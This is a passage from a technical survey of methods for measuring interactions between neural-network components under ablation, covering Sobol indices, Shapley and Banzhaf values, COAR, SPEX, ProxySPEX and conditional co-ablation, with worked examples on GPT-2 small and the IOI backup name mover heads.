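This identity holds because, when all inputs except i are fixed, the two outputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the mean squared difference between two such draws is twice the distribution's variance. Only terms that contain i can then vary. Their variance, averaged over the other inputs, is the sum of Var f_u over all sets u that contain i, and dividing this sum by Var f gives T_i. Sobol′ presents the identity as a slight generalisation of earlier formulas by Jansen and colleagues and by Šaltenis and Dzemyda, and the estimator based on it is usually named after Jansen.

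The formula compares two runs that differ in one input, so variance-based analysis also changes one component at a time. The geometric objection is therefore less about how many inputs change than about where they start. Saltelli and colleagues accept this in their own classification, which counts Morris's method as global because it makes changes from many points in the input space, even though each change involves only one factor.

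For masks we can write the connection out. Let D_i be the metric with component i present minus the metric with it absent, for some base state of the other components. D_i is a random quantity, since the base state is random, and the ordinary effect Δ_i is its value when all the others are present. Redrawing a component's state changes it only half the time, so

T_i = E[D_i²] / (4 Var f) and S_i = (E[D_i])² / (4 Var f).

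The total index T_i uses the average of the squared effects D_i over base states, whereas the first-order index S_i uses the square of their average. Positive and negative effects can therefore cancel in S_i, as they do in the XOR network, where D_A is −1 with B present and +1 with B absent. The difference T_i − S_i is the variance of D_i across base states, divided by 4 Var f. It is zero exactly when removing component i has the same effect regardless of which other components are missing.

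Single ablation measures a component's effect from one base state, whereas T_i averages the squared effect over many. Only the averaging helps with redundancy. In the OR network, the mean of D_A is already 1/2 without squaring, and this mean has a sign. Squaring prevents effects of opposite sign from cancelling and makes the shares of variance add up, but it also makes harmful and helpful components look alike.

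The total index can also guide pruning. If we fix component i as present or absent and keep varying the others, the mean squared error is 2T_i times the variance of the original metric. A component with a tiny total index is therefore safe to fix in a typical damaged network. The guarantee is weaker for groups. Sobol′ proves that fixing a group of inputs at a random setting gives an error below three times the group's total index with probability of at least one half. Removing the whole group is just one of these settings, out of more than a million for a group of 20 components, and the theorem allows the error there to be much larger.

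### How much an additive score can explain

The first-order indices also provide a ceiling for every method that gives each component a fixed weight. Consider the additive model made up of the mean and the first-order terms, f_∅ + Σ_i f_i(X_i). Its error consists of the interaction terms, and these are uncorrelated with every additive function, because each of them averages to zero over some input that any given single-input term does not contain. Choosing another additive model leaves the interactions in place and adds a further error on top. The model made from the first-order terms is therefore the best one in mean squared error. Since its error is the variance of all the interactions, the share of variance it explains is

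Σ_i S_i.

Sobol′ derives this error as a special case of a theorem about dropping all terms above a chosen order. He suggests estimating the low-order indices to check whether a model consists mostly of low-order effects.

Each mask entry m_i takes only two values, so any function of it can be written as a constant plus a weight times (1 − m_i). The best additive model therefore has the form b + Σ_i w_i (1 − m_i), which Shah and colleagues use to define an attribution. The best weight w_i is the mean of D_i. No choice of weights can explain more than Σ_i S_i of the variance across random masks, so no additive prediction can have a correlation with the measured outputs above the square root of that sum. An additive model can explain at most 2/3 of the variance for the AND and OR networks and none for XOR, where the best additive prediction is a constant 1/2.

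Single effects can fall well short of the ceiling. If we use Δ_A and Δ_B as the weights for the OR network, we predict a metric of 1 for every mask, which is wrong by 1 when both components are absent. The mean squared error is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16, so always predicting the mean would be more accurate. The same is true for the AND network.

Interactions can still matter when the ceiling is high. Sobol′ gives the example of a function that multiplies eight factors, each depending on a different input, so each input's effect scales with the other seven factors. Two important inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each, the other six have 0.021 each, and the largest interaction, between the first two, has an index of 0.110. The first-order indices sum to about 0.78, so an additive model explains more than three quarters of the variance even though the function is a pure product.

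The best additive model for random masks can also be inaccurate about the intact network. In the non-additive network with values 4, 3, 2 and −1, it explains 93% of the variance but predicts 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 under every mask. The prediction from single effects is exact for the first three masks and wrong by 2 for the last. People who care mainly about the intact network and its neighbours have reason to prefer the single effects, even though the other model has a smaller average squared error.

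### Two indices with the same name

Researchers have applied this mathematics to neural networks in two ways, which produce quite different scores. The first holds the prompt fixed and ablates components independently at random, which gives the random-mask index. Everything above applies to this index because the experimenter draws each component's state and can make the draws independent.

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) apply the same calculation to parts of an input image instead of parts of a network. They hold one image fixed, cover its regions with random masks and split the variance of the classifier's score among the regions. The masks take any value between 0 and 1, so a region can be partly faded towards a baseline colour. They motivate the method with a face in which hiding one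 eye or the mouth barely lowers the score but hiding both lowers it a lot, as in the OR network. They also say the first-order term approximates the older practice of hiding one region at a time. This holds when the score is nearly additive, but in the OR network the one-at-a-time effect is 0 and the first-order index is 1/3.

The other approach lets the prompt vary. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, run a transformer on a prompt, replace one component's activation at the final position with its activation on a partner prompt, and compare the two outputs. If Y is the original logit difference and Y_swap the one after the replacement, their index is

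E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var Y),

where both the average and the variance are over prompts. This is the activation-resampling index. It looks just like the squared-difference formula for T_i, with a component's activation in the role of the redrawn input.

The resemblance is only partial, because the other inputs in the formula for T_i take independent random values, while here the other components start from their ordinary state on the original prompt, and only those after the replaced one can change as a result. The denominator is the same for every component, so the index ranks components by their mean squared one-at-a-time effect. It averages over prompts but not over combinations of missing components. If two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, replacing either one alone leaves the answer intact, and both get a low index. The activation-resampling index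 therefore misses this redundancy, which is the problem that motivates using the random-mask index.

Activations are also far from independent, since they all derive from the same prompt and later ones derive from earlier ones. Suppose a metric is A + B, where A and B are the outputs of two components, and both always equal the same random sign, +1 or −1. If the two signs were independent, each component would have an index of 1/2. Here, replacing one component's output with its value from another random prompt gives that component an index of only 1/4, because the correlation doubles the variance in the denominator. The indices therefore sum to 1/2 instead of 1, even though the metric is additive.

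Guo and colleagues address this problem by bounding the distance between their index and an ideal Sobol index for independent activations. The bound grows with the dependence between components and with how much a swap differs from a true random redraw. They choose each partner prompt from the ten closest to the original in output and in a rough attribution profile. The swaps therefore aren't random redraws, but the replacement activations stay closer to those the model would normally process. An ideal index can't exceed 1, so they treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the network outside its usual range.

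An index above 1 can also arise from components that normally offset each other. If the metric is 2A − B and both outputs again equal the same random sign, replacing A's output with its output on a random prompt gives an index of 4. Each activation is ordinary on its own, and only the combination is new. Name movers and negative name movers similarly push the answer in opposite directions, so an index above 1 for one of them could simply mean that the other no longer offsets it.

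Another way to handle dependence is to trace it to independent sources. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network's input features, writing them as functions of independent noise terms before dividing up the output's uncertainty. The method needs a causal graph of the features with no hidden common causes. The activations inside a transformer don't meet that condition unless the graph also includes the prompt, which is a common cause of all of them.

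## The case for joint ablations that keep the sign

Some researchers keep the averaging over base states that lets variance indices detect redundancy, but they don't square the effects, because squaring hides whether a component helps or harms. They ablate many components together, report average effects with their signs, and list the important interactions individually instead of including them in shares of variance.

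For two components, the signed interaction is

I_AB = f(both present) − f(only A present) − f(only B present) + f(neither present).

The interaction is +1 for the AND network and −1 for the OR network, although the two have identical Sobol indices. A positive value means that the components depend on each other. A negative value means that they contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions, usually because one can replace the other. It can also mean that they interfere with each other, as in the XOR network, where the value is −2.

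### Writing a joint effect as a sum

Larger sets need more terms. Let Δ_U be the fall in the metric when a whole set U of components is out, with Δ_∅ = 0. The Möbius term of a set T is

J_T = Σ_{R ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|R|} Δ_R,

where |T| is the number of components in T. For a single component, J_A is just Δ_A. For a pair, J_AB = Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B, which equals −I_AB when everything else is intact. The sign flips because J counts what ablation takes away. Adding up the terms of all non-empty subsets of U gives back Δ_U exactly, which is the theorem that Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved for ablation effects.

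In the pruning example from the earlier sections, 3 points need A or B and 1 point needs C. Only two Möbius terms are nonzero, J_C = 1 and J_AB = 3. They show that removing A alone loses nothing, removing A and C loses 1 point, and removing A and B loses 3. The signed terms therefore identify both the right single component to prune and the right pair. Single ablation got the pair wrong, and the total indices got the single component wrong.

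Möbius terms are hard to measure precisely. The term for a set of k components adds and subtracts 2^k measured values. If each value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the term's error has standard deviation 2^(k/2) σ, or 32σ for a set of ten. An earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms directly failed in practice, and Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) blame this amplification of noise. Their method for finding interactions, *SPEX*, estimates Fourier coefficients instead and converts them afterwards.

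### Banzhaf and Shapley values

The Fourier coefficients are the c_A, c_B and c_AB of the previous section, extended to any number of components. In the same notation, every metric on masks has the form

f = Σ_T c_T Π_{i∈T} s_i,

with one coefficient c_T for each set T. When every component is present half the time, the random-mask indices are

S_i = c_i² / Var f and T_i = Σ_{T∋i} c_T² / Var f.

The signed scores come from the same coefficients before squaring. The Banzhaf value of component i is its effect D_i averaged over all base states of the other components, and it equals 2c_i. The first-order index is therefore the squared Banzhaf value divided by 4 Var f. Averaging the signed pair interaction over the states of the remaining components gives 4c_ij.

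The Shapley value averages the same effects with different weights. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of i is the average change in the metric when its turn comes. Over any one order the changes add up to the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one, so the Shapley values do too. (Shapley effects, despite the name, divide up the variance rather than the output.) Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a faster successor to SPEX, list formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into these and several other scores. In the notation used here, theirs for the Shapley value is

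φ_i = 2 Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} c_T / |T|.

In a network that works only when three components are all present, each of the three has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because the other two are both present in a quarter of the base states. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to the full metric of 1.

Shapley and Banzhaf values also differ in how much they reflect the intact network, which is the one people actually run. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Δ_i, the effect of ablating head i alone, has a weight of 1/144 in the Shapley value and 2^−143, which is practically zero, in the Banzhaf value.

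A single signed score for each component doesn't recover everything that squaring loses. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are both 1/2 for each component of the AND and OR networks. Both are zero for each component of the XOR network, where the total index is 1. In the pruning example, both are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, so they lead to the same mistake as the total indices when only one component has to be removed. The argument for signed scores is much stronger when the interactions are reported too. Someone who has all the coefficients can square them to obtain the Sobol indices, but nobody can recover the signs from the indices.

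Computing these values exactly takes 2^n runs, so people usually fit a simpler function to runs with random masks. KernelSHAP, the best-known example, fits a linear function to estimate Shapley values. *PolySHAP* adds interaction terms to the fit and gets better estimates on various benchmark datasets. It also contains a proof that adding pair terms gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as the common sampling trick of running every mask together with its complement. The formula above suggests why. Switching every component to its opposite state leaves the even-order terms unchanged, so they cancel when we subtract the two runs, and Shapley values use only the odd-order terms.

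### Interactions at one input and on average

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris reached a similar decomposition from resample ablation, in work done mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They warn in their post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*: "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!"

Their generalised Wick product decomposition (GWPD) explains the output at one particular input. Take f(x, y) = xy, with observed values x₀ and y₀ and averages μ_x and μ_y. Resampling x alone changes the output by (x₀ − μ_x) y₀ on average, which is zero whenever y₀ is zero, however important x is at other inputs. So they also average over y, and the contribution of x becomes (x₀ − μ_x) μ_y. The contribution of y is (y₀ − μ_y) μ_x. After subtracting both of these and the mean output from x₀y₀, what remains is the interaction,

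(x₀ − μ_x)(y₀ − μ_y) − Cov(x, y).

It measures how far x₀ and y₀ depart together from their averages, beyond what we would expect from their covariance. The same subtraction works for any function of two or more inputs.

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero and the GWPD terms are those of the Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition, evaluated at one point rather than squared and averaged. If each component is present half the time, the terms evaluated at the intact network are the Fourier coefficients, so the sign of the interaction distinguishes the AND network from the OR network.

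The companion decomposition, GCPD (C for cumulant), concerns averages over the whole distribution. Its interaction between x and y is the average output when they vary together as they naturally do, minus the average output when they vary independently. For f = xy, this is their covariance. It differs from the random-mask indices because it is zero for every network under independent masks, including XOR. It detects only interactions that matter given how the inputs normally occur together. MacLeod and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues' backup name mover experiments measured something close to this quantity and gave a large value.

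The number of terms still doubles with every added input, so neither decomposition is practical for all the heads of a model at once. For a handful of suspected heads, MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to compare the heads' joint effect with the sum of their single effects. The two can agree even when the heads interact, because several interactions can cancel.

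### COAR: a regression on random ablations

Shah and colleagues developed the most thoroughly tested method of this kind, COAR (component attribution via regression), which finds the weights in their additive formula for an attribution. For one input, they ablate a random set containing a fixed share of all components, run the network, and record the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They repeat this many thousands of times with new sets, then choose the weights that minimise the squared error of the formula's predictions.

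| Network | Components | Ablated per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

The best additive weight is an average of D_i, so COAR's weights are much like Banzhaf values, except that COAR keeps 90% or 95% of the other components instead of half.

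Shah and colleagues tested the weights on new random sets of the same size. The average correlation between predicted and measured outputs was 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50, where summing the effects of ablating each filter alone had reached only 0.34. COAR also beat single ablation and three gradient-based methods on the vision transformer. Raising the ablated share for the ResNet-18 from the 10% used in fitting to 12.5% and 15% lowered the correlation to 0.70 and 0.68, so the weights remain predictive for somewhat more damaged networks. COAR still outperformed the other methods when it was fitted to between a fifth and a half as many runs. They report that it also made useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

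These correlations say something about the Sobol indices, although Shah and colleagues don't compute any. A well-fitted regression should come close to the ceiling for additive models, so its squared correlation is an estimate of Σ_i S_i at the chosen ablation rate. It gives about 0.55 for the ResNet-18 and 0.42 for the ResNet-50. (Drawing sets of a fixed size makes the masks slightly dependent, but with thousands of components this hardly matters.)

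Both figures are probably too low, because the regression estimates its weights from a limited number of runs, fewer than five per weight for the ResNet-50. If the interactions act like random noise in an ordinary least-squares fit, a true first-order share of 0.53 would produce the observed correlation of 0.65. The same correction raises the ResNet-18 figure only to 0.57. By this estimate, interactions make up a little under half of the variance in both networks.

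Single ablation therefore did poorly on the ResNet-50 for two reasons. No set of fixed weights could have predicted the outputs well, and the single-ablation effects are the wrong weights for networks with 5% of their filters missing. COAR fixes only the second problem.

### Editing a model by its signed scores

The sign matters most when the aim is to improve a network by removing parts of it. Shah and colleagues compare each component's average weight on a set of target examples with its average weight on reference examples, divide the difference by its standard error, and ablate the components with the most negative results. These components hurt performance on the target examples more than on the reference examples.

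In one experiment, a ResNet-18 had learned to treat a small blue square as a sign of the class "airplane", because half of the airplane pictures in its training data contained one. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters, chosen using only ten pairs of images, raised accuracy on the altered images to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point. On a benchmark of faces, ablating 26 of 22,720 filters raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall accuracy by 5%. Ablating filters from the positive end of the list instead damages one class, and ablating eight of them reduced accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%.

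These edits are good evidence that the signs are right for the components at the extremes of the ranking. They don't require accurate predictions for the thousands of components in the middle, and additive weights are enough because the sets are small.

### Heads that carry information from an image

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted COAR to attention heads. They gave ten models photographs that each had one main object and prompted them to name it. To ablate a head, they replaced the image information available to it with an average and left the text information intact. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

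Kim and colleagues then ablated many heads in each run and fitted a linear model to the resulting logits. The fit explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten models. They ranked the heads by their weights in the fit, then tested the ranking by ablating all heads and restoring them in order, highest first, until the logit reached 80% of its normal level. This took fewer heads than ranking them by single ablation, by attention to the image, or at random. The regression ranking also needed the fewest heads in the reverse test, which removes heads from the intact model until the logit falls below 20%.

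We would expect small single effects even if other heads did not compensate for a missing one. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so in an additive network the average head would account for 0.1% of the logit, and a head with 5% would be exceptional. Kim and colleagues take the small effects as a sign that the work is distributed and that other heads may compensate, but the good linear fit suggests that most of the variance is additive. Better evidence for redundancy is that removing the behaviour took many more heads than restoring it, and that this gap grew with model size. The restoration tests show that regression weights are more useful than single effects for choosing a set of heads, even when the network is largely additive on average.

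### Replacing the line with a curve

A linear model can't show which components interact. At a 2025 workshop, Mammeri and Gagné presented a variant of COAR that replaces the linear model with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which each connection applies its own learned curve and the nodes only add. They approximate the fitted network with a formula and take its mixed partial derivatives. The derivative with respect to two components is zero if their effects are additive, so it serves as a smooth counterpart of the signed pair interaction. In the abstract, they claim more accurate predictions than linear attribution on standard image classifiers, but they call the results preliminary and give no figures.

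*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to inputs instead of components. The classifiers it studies identify sprays of particles from collider experiments. For each spray, the researchers made 50,000 small random changes to the particles and fitted a KAN to the classifier's response. For the deepest version of a transformer designed for this task, the KAN typically explained 99% of the variance in the classifier's response to new changes, compared with 85% to 88% for an ordinary transformer.

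Laatu and colleagues don't compare the KAN with a linear fit, so the gain from including interactions is unknown. Small changes are also an easy case, because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short distance. Ablation makes a large jump between two states, and if the training data contain only those two states, they don't determine the slope of the curve at either end. The plain difference I_AB doesn't have this problem.

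### SPEX: decoding interactions from designed masks

Even modest networks have too many possible interactions to list. With 100 components, there are about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets. Kang and colleagues developed it for the words, sentences or image patches of an input, but it works for anything that can be masked.

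SPEX first draws eight random lists of components. For each of the 256 subsets of these lists, it masks the components that appear in an odd number of the lists in that subset. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs then gives 256 numbers, each the sum of a different group of the original coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient.

SPEX then identifies which set each isolated coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs for each of several dozen lists of components, switching the listed components to the opposite state in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set shares an odd number of components with the list. For the pair {2, 5}, switching component 2 alone reverses the sign, while switching both leaves it unchanged. The pattern of reversals across the lists identifies the set. Kang and colleagues take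 the lists from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so they can still recover the set when noise has corrupted some of the signs.

SPEX uses three different samplings, each with its own eight random lists. When it finds a coefficient in one sampling, it subtracts that coefficient from the groups that contain it in the other two. This often leaves another coefficient alone in its group, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients. For 100 components, this takes about 20,000 runs in total.

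On language-model inputs too long for methods that list every interaction, SPEX predicted the outputs of masked prompts up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. It can also identify specific interactions. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", scoring each word separately attributes positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the interaction between them.

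### ProxySPEX: decision trees as a stand-in

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for their subsets, so that an important triple tends to contain important pairs. They observed this pattern in 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning, where more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member from a large interaction also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees are good at finding this structure because they choose one variable at a time.

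ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to the network's outputs under ordinary random masks. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, without running the network again.

A single tree for the OR network shows how the conversion works. The tree first splits on A. If A is present, the output is 1. If not, the tree splits on B and outputs 1 if B is present and 0 if it is absent. The split on B alone has a mean of 1/2 and a coefficient of 1/2 for B. At each split, the conversion averages the coefficients of the two branches and assigns half their difference (present minus absent) to the same sets with the splitting component added. For the split on A, this gives a mean of 3/4, coefficients of 1/4 for A and for B, and −1/4 for the pair. These are the coefficients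 of the OR network, including the negative sign. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the sentiment and captioning tests.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They separately studied three groups of three layers, from the beginning, middle and end of the model, each with 96 heads. For each group they ran 5,000 random masks, set the outputs of the masked heads to zero, and measured accuracy on 120 questions. They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. At every pruning level they tested, these heads gave higher accuracy on the remaining 111 questions than heads chosen by a linear model fitted to the same runs, or the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size.

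In a later summary, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) add that pruning this way can even improve performance on the task. They describe the early layers as mostly linear, with heads contributing largely independently. Interactions, mainly between heads in the same layer, become more important in later layers.

The pruning comparison supports using interactions, but it covers only one model and one subject, with 111 questions. At that sample size, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Two features of the design make the description of the layers less certain.

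Accuracy can depend on combinations of heads even when their effects on the logits are additive, because a model answers a question correctly only if the right option scores highest. Removing either of two heads may leave the right answer narrowly ahead, while removing both lets another option win. Later layers could therefore look more interactive simply because their heads more often decide close answers.

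The ablation itself also produces some of the interaction within layers. After zeroing some heads in a layer, Butler and colleagues multiply the outputs of the rest by 32 divided by the number of heads left. This keeps the total at a normal size, but it makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are missing. With random masks, the factor typically varies between about 1.7 and 2.4. The rescaling can't explain all of the interaction, because it was the same in the early layers, where interactions were weak. Repeating the experiment with logit differences and without rescaling would show how much of the pattern remains.

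### Are the interactions sparse?

Naming interactions is only useful if a small number of them matter. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network has few important interactions if it meets three conditions, one of which is that it becomes more confident as less of its input is hidden. However, the theorem concerns input variables. Attention heads need not behave in the same way, since restoring a negative name mover head makes GPT-2 small less confident in the right name.

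The best empirical evidence also comes from inputs. On the sentiment and captioning examples, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its coefficients explained more than 90% of the variance. SPEX assumes sparsity, but this is still a fair test of it, because a short list of coefficients couldn't predict the outputs so well if the true function needed a long one. Butler and colleagues report no such figure for attention heads, so the percentages for linear and interaction effects in Llama describe the fitted trees, and it is unclear how closely the trees match the model.

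For components, the linear fits provide an indirect check. If Kim and colleagues' regression explains over three quarters of the variance with one weight per head, the coefficients of those models are already very sparse, because 2^1024 were possible for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The ResNets are a harder case because nearly half of the variance lies outside the first-order terms, and the ResNet-50 has 258 million pairs of filters. If the remaining variance is concentrated in a few hundred pairs, a method like ProxySPEX could identify them. If it is spread evenly over all pairs, each has about two billionths of the total, and listing individual interactions would not be useful, though a variance index could still measure their overall size. Fitting a surrogate with interactions and comparing its accuracy on unseen masks with that of the linear fit would help to distinguish the two cases, but Shah and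 colleagues fitted only linear models.

Sparsity also depends on how we write the function. Suppose a behaviour survives as long as any one of ten heads works. Starting from the intact network, the Möbius form needs only one term, for all ten heads together. The Fourier form needs all 1,024 coefficients, and each of them except the constant has a size of only 1/1,024. Random masks that remove half of the heads would almost never reveal the redundancy, because only one mask in 1,024 removes all ten. SPEX and ProxySPEX would probably report that none of the heads matters, and a high score for predicting the effects of random masks would not expose the error. This isn't a serious problem for groups of two or three backups.

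The hierarchy assumption can also fail. In the XOR network, neither component has a coefficient of its own, so no first split reduces a decision tree's error, and there is no basis for making the second. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do badly when an interaction has a large coefficient but its subsets don't. SPEX doesn't need the hierarchy and could find such a pair, but it requires about ten times as many runs.

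## How far trained networks depart from additivity

Joint ablation is worth the extra runs only if the components of trained networks interact substantially. Much of the evidence that they do comes from self-repair, in which later components tend to compensate when an experimenter ablates an earlier one.

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they knocked out the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over the copying. In 2023 McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. As Khemais (2026) recounts in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, ablating an attention layer caused later layers to compensate, so the layer's importance score reflected that compensation as much as the layer's own role.

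*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible mechanisms besides backup heads. McDougall and colleagues (2024) described copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads have promoted, and so lowers it less when those heads are ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) proposed anti-erasure, in which later components that normally cancel part of a signal cancel less of it when the signal is weaker. They also pointed to normalisation. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so removing a large vector can scale up everything else.

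All of these mechanisms shrink the one-at-a-time effect of the component that normally performs the task. A dormant backup also has a small one-at-a-time effect, because it contributes little until another component fails.

### Eleven heads, separately and together

Gong and colleagues measured how much this matters on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, where the logit difference averaged 2.57 with the model intact. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and recorded how far the logit difference fell.

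| Ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The single effects of these 11 heads add up to a quarter of the logit difference, but together the heads account for half. Each of the two groups alone is close to additive, and nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the interaction between them. That interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than the two groups' separate effects combined. Gong and colleagues describe random sets of the same size as approximately additive.

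They also measured each head's direct contribution, which is how far its own output moves the final logits towards the right name, ignoring any effect on later components. The name movers contribute 2.52. When they are removed, the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39. The backups make up for 1.11 of the loss and the other heads for 1.17, so the other heads compensate at least as much as the documented backups. Part of the other heads' increase probably comes from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress, but the totals don't separate these from the rest.

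In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their intact outputs, so the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is direct evidence that the backups' response accounts for some of the repair.

### Scoring each head twice

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) finds such backups. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers. CoAx then measures every other head's effect twice, once with S intact and once with S ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effects grow.

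Let z_0 be the logits of the intact network for the whole vocabulary, and let z_M be the logits after ablating a set M. The score of head i is

E(z_S − z_{S∪{i}}) − E(z_0 − z_{{i}}),

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. If the change to token k's logit is v_k and the intact network gives that token probability p_k, then E is the average over prompts of

Σ_k p_k (v_k − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ_k p_k v_k.

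This is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and correctly gives a score of zero. With 141 candidate heads, the method needs 284 runs per prompt.

The change in head i's effect is the sum of the Möbius terms from the previous section for every set made up of head i and at least one member of S. When S contains three name movers, there are seven such terms. CoAx measures their total without estimating them separately. Terms of opposite sign can cancel in that total.

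Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on one component at a time in the intact network can miss a backup completely. Suppose the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) b] w,

where w is the change that favours the right name, q is 1 with the primary set in place and 0 without it, and b is the activation of a backup head. An irrelevant head n doesn't appear in the formula. Let both heads have an activation of 1 in the intact network. Since q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so both the gradient with respect to b and the effect of ablating it are zero. The same is true of n. Any score computed from a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give the two heads the same value. Once the primary set is out, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup removes w while ablating n still changes nothing.

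The formula is a smooth version of the OR network, and it shows that better gradient estimates won't solve the problem. The intact network may still contain traces of its backups, because the proof excludes information about how components relate to each other. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts separates the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.93. This is partly due to depth, since all the backups are in layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0). Among heads in those layers, the AUROC drops to 0.78, compared with 0.91 for CoAx.

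### How well co-ablation finds the backups

Across all 141 candidate heads, CoAx identifies the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient method on the intact network. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gives 0.758, because heads that were already important before the removal still rank high. CoAx also outperforms single ablation with other ablation operators. With mean ablation, for example, CoAx reaches 0.974 and single ablation 0.753. However, only four of the eight documented backups are among the eight heads that CoAx ranks highest.

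Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the name movers, so these labels favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact network alone, selecting heads that attend to the right name and copy it. They treated five of these heads as dormant because their direct contributions were weak, and three of the five are documented backups. On this set CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation 0.444, so the way the first labels were made doesn't explain CoAx's advantage.

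They also tested whether normalisation produces the growth by holding the normalisation factors at their intact values. The backups kept about 80% of the growth and the AUROC rose to 0.983, so rescaling mostly adds noise to the ranking in this circuit.

A bigger limitation is that CoAx can find the backups for a known mechanism but not the mechanism itself, so the user has to know the primary set already. Supplying one of the three name movers is enough to reach an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowers it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues also selected 16 triples from 5,000 random ones because they resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. These triples gave an average AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than chance.

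The evidence from other circuits is much weaker. Across 12 tests with four kinds of primary heads, the CoAx ranking had an average correlation of 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads together with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest. This always did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But removing ten heads chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact network did 6.9 times as much damage as removing random ones, so this test doesn't show that the other models have dormant backups.

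### One head against everything that bypasses it

Self-repair is one kind of interaction among several. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure interactions in general by comparing the two directions of activation patching. Noising, which corrupts one head in a clean run, lowers the metric by the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is Δ_i with a replacement from the partner prompt. Denoising, which restores one head in a corrupted run, raises it by the pure indirect effect (PIE). The two effects are connected by

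NIE = PIE + INT,

where INT is the interaction between the head and its bypass, which consists of the residual stream entering the layer and the other heads in that layer. If Y(h, r) is the metric with the head in state h and its bypass in state r, each either clean (1) or corrupted (0), then

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

This is the signed interaction I_AB with the head as A and the bypass as B, so it is positive when the rest of the network increases the head's effect and negative when the rest reduces it.

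The table gives the values for five IOI heads, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs. The corrupted sentences contain three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

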